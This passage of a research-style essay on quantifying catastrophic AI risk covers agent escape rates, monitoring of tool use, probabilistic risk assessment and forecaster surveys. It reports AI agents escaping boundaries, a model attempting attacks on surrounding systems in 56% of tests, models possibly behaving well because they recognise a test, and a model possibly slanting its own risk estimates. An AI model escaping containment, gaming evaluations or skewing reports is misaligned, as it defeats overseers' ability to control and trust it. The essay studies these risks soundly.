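The companies have disclosed some escapes, which gives part of the numerator of an escape rate. The denominator would be the number of hours agents spent working with tools behind a boundary they were not supposed to cross. Suppose there were three escapes, and agents work 10 billion hours next year with the same escape rate. We should expect 3,000 more escapes if the first three happened in 10 million agent-hours, but only three more if they happened in 10 billion.

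Companies would have to break the hours down by model and by the safeguards in place, and agree on what counts as an escape. Copies of a model in the same test may escape together, so counting incidents makes more sense than counting agents.

Missed escapes are another problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that before the Hugging Face incident, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run that used tools. It now monitors all use of Astra with tools and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. With that system, OpenAI should be able to count the hours monitored and the confirmed violations. If every developer published those two totals, outsiders could calculate a rate.

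OpenAI has published one figure that has a denominator. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but how much so depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 tests would still allow a true rate as high as 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 would allow 0.3%. The rate also applies only to conditions designed to tempt the model, and Astra might have behaved well because it recognised a test.

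Even a good estimate of the escape rate would leave the second factor unknown, which is the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. If there had been five independent escapes and no catastrophe, that chance could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing by counting alone that it is below 1% would take about 300 harmless escapes. Since nobody should want that many escapes, analysts would have to estimate the chance from the steps an escaped agent would need to take to cause a catastrophe and how likely it would be to succeed at each one.

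## Calculating the risk from a model of how harm happens

Engineers can sometimes calculate how often to expect an accident even when they cannot count past ones. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they split an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall frequency. Nuclear engineers first applied PRA to whole power reactors in the 1970s, before the core of any commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted. A few researchers are now trying it on frontier AI.

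### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it.

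Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. (These numbers are invented.) The emergency cooling fails if its power supply fails, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or if both its pumps fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The fault tree gives the chance that the cooling fails:

10⁻⁴ + (10⁻² × 10⁻²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

The event tree multiplies this by the frequency of broken pipes:

10⁻³ × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ melts per reactor-year

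Engineers repeat the calculation for every way they can think of that an accident could start, then add up the results. They can do this without ever having seen a meltdown, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. But if one flood can knock out both pumps, the chance of losing both at once could be close to 1 in 100, and the calculated risk would be about 50 times too low.

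The study's team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, analysed two American reactors and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were weak, and the team had struggled to quantify failures with a shared cause and how operators would behave in an emergency. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

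Two months later, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let coolant escape, and the operators made the accident worse by misreading the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, at a time when regulators worried mostly about large pipes bursting. So it had pointed engineers towards the right kind of accident, even though its risk estimate was in doubt.

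The 1975 estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year has held up moderately well. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) examined five plants and estimated core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for accidents that start inside the plant, a range that includes the 1975 estimate. At the 1975 rate, the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years should have produced about one damaged core, and there have been at least five. If the three at Fukushima count as one accident, there have been three accidents. The chance of three or more when one is expected is about 8%. One of the three was at Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design that the 1975 study did not cover. American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. The 1975 rate implies 0.25 melts over that period, and the chance of one or more would be 22%.

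Rasmussen's team therefore probably underestimated the risk, perhaps by a factor of four or five but surely not by a factor of a thousand, which is respectable for a calculation made before the first accident. AI researchers have less to work with. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, whereas a language model can fail in ways that don't show in its output. There is also no table of failure rates for a model's safeguards or a terrorist's laboratory technique, as there is for pumps.

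### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the organisation that rated the companies' safety frameworks, published a PRA-style method for AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, and the researchers keep a handful that are realistic and in which AI might help.
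2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Pick an indicator of AI ability for each parameter, usually performance on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how the parameter would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
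6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each parameter from the range that an expert finds plausible, calculates the damage, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from specialists where data are lacking. Each round of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one parameter may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a round would average out that correlation.

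The result is a probability distribution of annual damage, which might show, for example, a 90% chance that losses will exceed $1 billion. A regulator can compare that probability with the level of risk it is willing to tolerate, which it couldn't do with a capability threshold alone.

### One ransomware gang at a time

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers published the full working for one of them, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

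Nobody knows how many such gangs there are. The researchers started with an estimated 700 "affiliates", who use ransomware supplied by its developers in return for a share of the proceeds, and assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right kind. They took 40% of the gangs to attack firms of this size, 40% of those to both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those to get in through a software flaw:

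200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

They rounded this to 10. They had three rough figures for yearly attacks per gang: 150 from the hours a gang can work, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from how often a gang must succeed to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200.

An attack has to succeed at every step:

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
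| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. The total without AI is therefore

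10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers could check the ransom part of the total, about $20 million, against real payments. Scaling it up from these 100 criminals to an estimated 3,000 worldwide gives $600 million, while victims paid $813 million in 2024. The rough match is encouraging, but errors in different parts of the model can cancel out. The figure of 350 attacks came from assuming that a gang succeeds about 35 times a year, in 10% of its attempts, but in the finished model a gang succeeds only about 13 times a year.

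Multiplying best guesses also gives too low an average when the ranges are lopsided. There could be as few as one gang or as many as 40, so the true number could be much further above 10 than below it. SaferAI's simulations use a distribution for such quantities whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If we take 1 and 40 as the outer limits, the mean number of gangs is 13.5. The same calculation for attacks per gang, with limits of 75 and 500, gives a mean of 229. Multiplying the two means gives about 3,100 attacks a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses.

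With the gangs using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated damage ranged from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The most likely value was $103 million. The $1 million difference from the estimate without AI doesn't measure AI's effect, because that estimate is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the damage that a model like Astra could do.

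### Nine experts and a language model

Those figures came from a language model simulating experts. SaferAI had also invited 43 human specialists to make estimates, and nine took part, working only on the ransomware model. For each of ten parameters at each of five levels of AI ability, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. Each person made 50 sets of estimates. They then discussed their disagreements at an online workshop run by "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and revised their answers.

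The experts agreed more on the chance that a step would succeed than on the number of attackers or the amount of damage. For example, some thought AI would do little to increase the number of gangs, because the hard part of joining the business is gaining trust (the ransomware group LockBit asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin). Others expected new gangs to work without an affiliation and reuse old ransomware code. One expert, apparently without having looked at the baseline, gave a value for the world with AI that was a third of it.

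For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI used only estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the parameters together widens the gap, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight kinds of attack may therefore be too low.

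In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the effect was an artefact. Their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values that pull up an average. The models also assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders never improve, which pushes the estimates upwards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

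SaferAI also tested whether an outside reviewer would notice bad estimates. The researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. They raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and of gaining administrator privileges from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting data from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three. He suggested 60% for the first, called the second "a little high", and did not think collecting data would be much of an obstacle.

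Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. One reviewer is weak evidence for that, especially since they had warned him that some values might be false. The published log covers only the three altered estimates, so we can't tell how many genuine ones he also disputed. Still, the test shows why someone has to review each step. In the ransomware model, the three false values together would have moved the overall chance of success only from 6.4% to 3.9%, because they push it in opposite directions. Nobody looking only at the total would have suspected anything.

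### No baseline for loss of control

The methodology paper notes in a parenthesis that for loss of control "there is no 'baseline'". This is the method's most serious limitation for catastrophic risk, because the third step is to estimate the risk without AI and the fifth is to have experts adjust that estimate. An expert who knows that gangs get into 60% of the networks they attack can argue about whether AI raises that to 70% or 80%. Experts have no earlier figure to adjust for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

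SaferAI has the same difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero. The analyst then has to propose an absolute number of attempts, which is much harder than estimating a change from a baseline.

Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect the method to extend to loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. The structure probably does carry over. An analyst could multiply the chances that a model tries to escape, gets out, is not stopped in time and then causes a catastrophe. But those chances are hard to estimate. If experts could say only that each of the four lies between 1% and 50%, the product could be anything from one in 100 million to 6%. It would reach those extremes only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, but that could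 easily happen because a more capable model would be better at every step.

The steps are also less settled. SaferAI could use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, for cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for loss of control or for biological and chemical weapons.

### Bands and lookalikes

Wisakanto, Rogero, Casheekar and Mallah ask for less precision in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Their assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from a few chosen attacks. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features of the system that could cause them. They then give each path a band for severity and a band for likelihood, and the bands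 span orders of magnitude.

Murray and colleagues give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for the likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Once tests have found the capability, the first factor is 1. If the chance of misuse in a year is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that misuse ends in mass deaths is between 0.1% and 1%, the annual risk is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is in the middle of that range on a log scale. A range reflects poor evidence better than a figure like 3.7%, but it leaves the regulator just as unsure whether the system passes.

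The main advantage of Wisakanto and colleagues' approach is in finding scenarios. SaferAI admits that its own selection favours attacks that have happened before, and considers Wisakanto and colleagues' search so thorough that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. An assessor with limited time would still have to leave some out.

In a "lookalike" approach, analysts choose past events without AI that resemble the one they fear, and use the whole distribution of how often those events happen and how bad they are instead of modeling each step. For example, losses from ordinary cyberattacks might stand in for losses from AI-assisted ones. This helps with rare, very large events, which SaferAI's method handles badly because it relies on experts' estimates of averages.

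The weak point is the far end of the distribution, where there are few events to borrow. Suppose attacks that cost more than $100 million happen once a year, and larger ones get rarer according to

attacks per year costing more than x = (x / $100 million)^(−α)

If α is 1, an attack costing more than $10 billion happens once in 100 years. If α is 1.5, it happens once in 1,000 years. A few dozen past attacks might not be enough to tell which value is right. The analyst also has to assume that AI changes neither α nor the once-a-year rate, although people worry about AI because it might change both. For loss of control, the analyst could use computer worms or invasive species as an analogy, but the choice would largely determine the answer.

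### How far forecasters disagree

The most direct method is to ask people to estimate the total risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

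*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their median probability that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Since the wording could double the median, many respondents probably didn't have a firm estimate in mind.

Discussion has not closed the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. After weeks of reading and argument, the two groups still differed by a factor of about 170.

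Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, their final answers become yearly rates:

−ln(1 − 0.20) / 77 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³

−ln(1 − 0.0012) / 77 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ a year for all AI combined falls between the groups' estimates, so they would disagree about whether the world currently meets it. They would agree that the world does not meet the much stricter limit borrowed from nuclear regulation, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for extinction, because even the sceptics' estimate is about 30 times higher.

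None of these forecasts deserves much trust as a measurement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and AI experts have no track record on extinction. The forecasts also predate the current models, and both groups probably think the risk changes from year to year. SaferAI's method is more promising because it asks experts about single steps, and they can have evidence about, for example, how often hackers get past a firewall.

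### When the model itself is wrong

A calculated risk can be wrong because an input is off, or because the whole argument has a flaw. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg deal with the second problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which was prompted by claims that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. They split the total in two:

risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

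Take a risk model that gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁶. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk is 10⁻³ if it is. Then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The total risk is eleven times the model's estimate, and about 91% of it comes from the chance that the calculation is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻⁹ would only lower the total to 10⁻⁵, while halving the chance of a flaw would cut it almost in half.

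A risk calculation can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct, because the model behind it may contain a false assumption. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction.

The correction limits what a developer can prove with any risk model. Suppose the risk is 1% a year if the model is wrong. To show that it meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the developer must be at least 99% sure that the model is right, however low the model's estimate is. Few people would claim that much confidence in a first attempt at modelling loss of control.

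The correction also needs a value for the risk if the argument fails, and that value can't come from the failed argument. An engineer whose safety case for a self-driving car failed could use crash records, or at worst experience with other vehicles. An AI analyst has little besides the forecasts. With the sceptics' forecast of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, a 1% chance of error adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the total, which hardly matters beside a calculated risk of 10⁻⁶. With the worried group's 2.9 × 10⁻³, it adds 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 29 times the calculated risk. The analyst therefore still needs a reference rate, even with a model built to do without one.

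### Objections and replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray, Wisakanto and others who developed these methods co-wrote it, so the doubts they express about the methods are stronger evidence than their hopes for them.

Workshop participants worried most about what the models leave out. A PRA adds up the risk from the scenarios that someone thought of, so its total is a lower bound. That may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first. But a tolerance is an upper limit, so a lower bound can show that a system exceeds it but not that the system stays within it. Jackson and colleagues accept that enforcing thresholds may require upper bounds and conservative assumptions.

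Risk modellers can include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens by a route the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this option but set the term to zero for simplicity. Zero is almost certainly too low, and Collman and colleagues would want the developer to enter a guess instead.

Another concern is that adding detail can make a model look more precise than it is. Each new parameter may be correlated with all the others, so going from five parameters to ten raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from 10 to 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Participants doubted that the extra detail was worth adding while the data are so poor.

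One reply is to build several simple risk models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If they all rank one safeguard above another, a developer can act on the ranking even when the models' estimates of total risk differ widely. The ranking doesn't help much with a risk tolerance, which is a limit on the total. The models can also agree because they share a mistake, which is more likely if the same language model supplies the estimates for all of them. Jackson and colleagues add that the language model would be estimating the dangers of systems much like itself, and that a capable one might slant its answers.

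A more persuasive reply is that a risk model exposes its assumptions. Someone who believes there are 30 ransomware gangs of the kind SaferAI describes can triple the $102 million figure. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to record the evidence and confidence behind each assumption. A new AI model or type of attack would then trigger a review of the assumptions it affects. They also report support for a system in which developers produce the basic risk models, independent evaluators challenge them, and no organisation audits a risk model it helped build.

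Insurers can test a flood model against real floods, but nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the data would come from the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. Analysts can still test parts of the model. Before an uplift study begins, they could publish a prediction of how much better novices will do with AI, and SaferAI says it hopes to take part in such tests. SaferAI also predicts that the number of attacks per ransomware gang will rise substantially once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks it uses. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice, and if it doesn't happen, some part of the model is wrong.

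Even this test would be hard to interpret, because AI, criminals and defences all change at the same time, and a rise in attacks could have other causes. Researchers can also test mostly the early steps. An experiment can show whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but no ethical experiment can show how often that help would end in an epidemic. Rasmussen's team faced a similar gap, with data on pumps and valves but none on meltdowns in commercial reactors. However, the physics of the reactors stayed the same while they worked.
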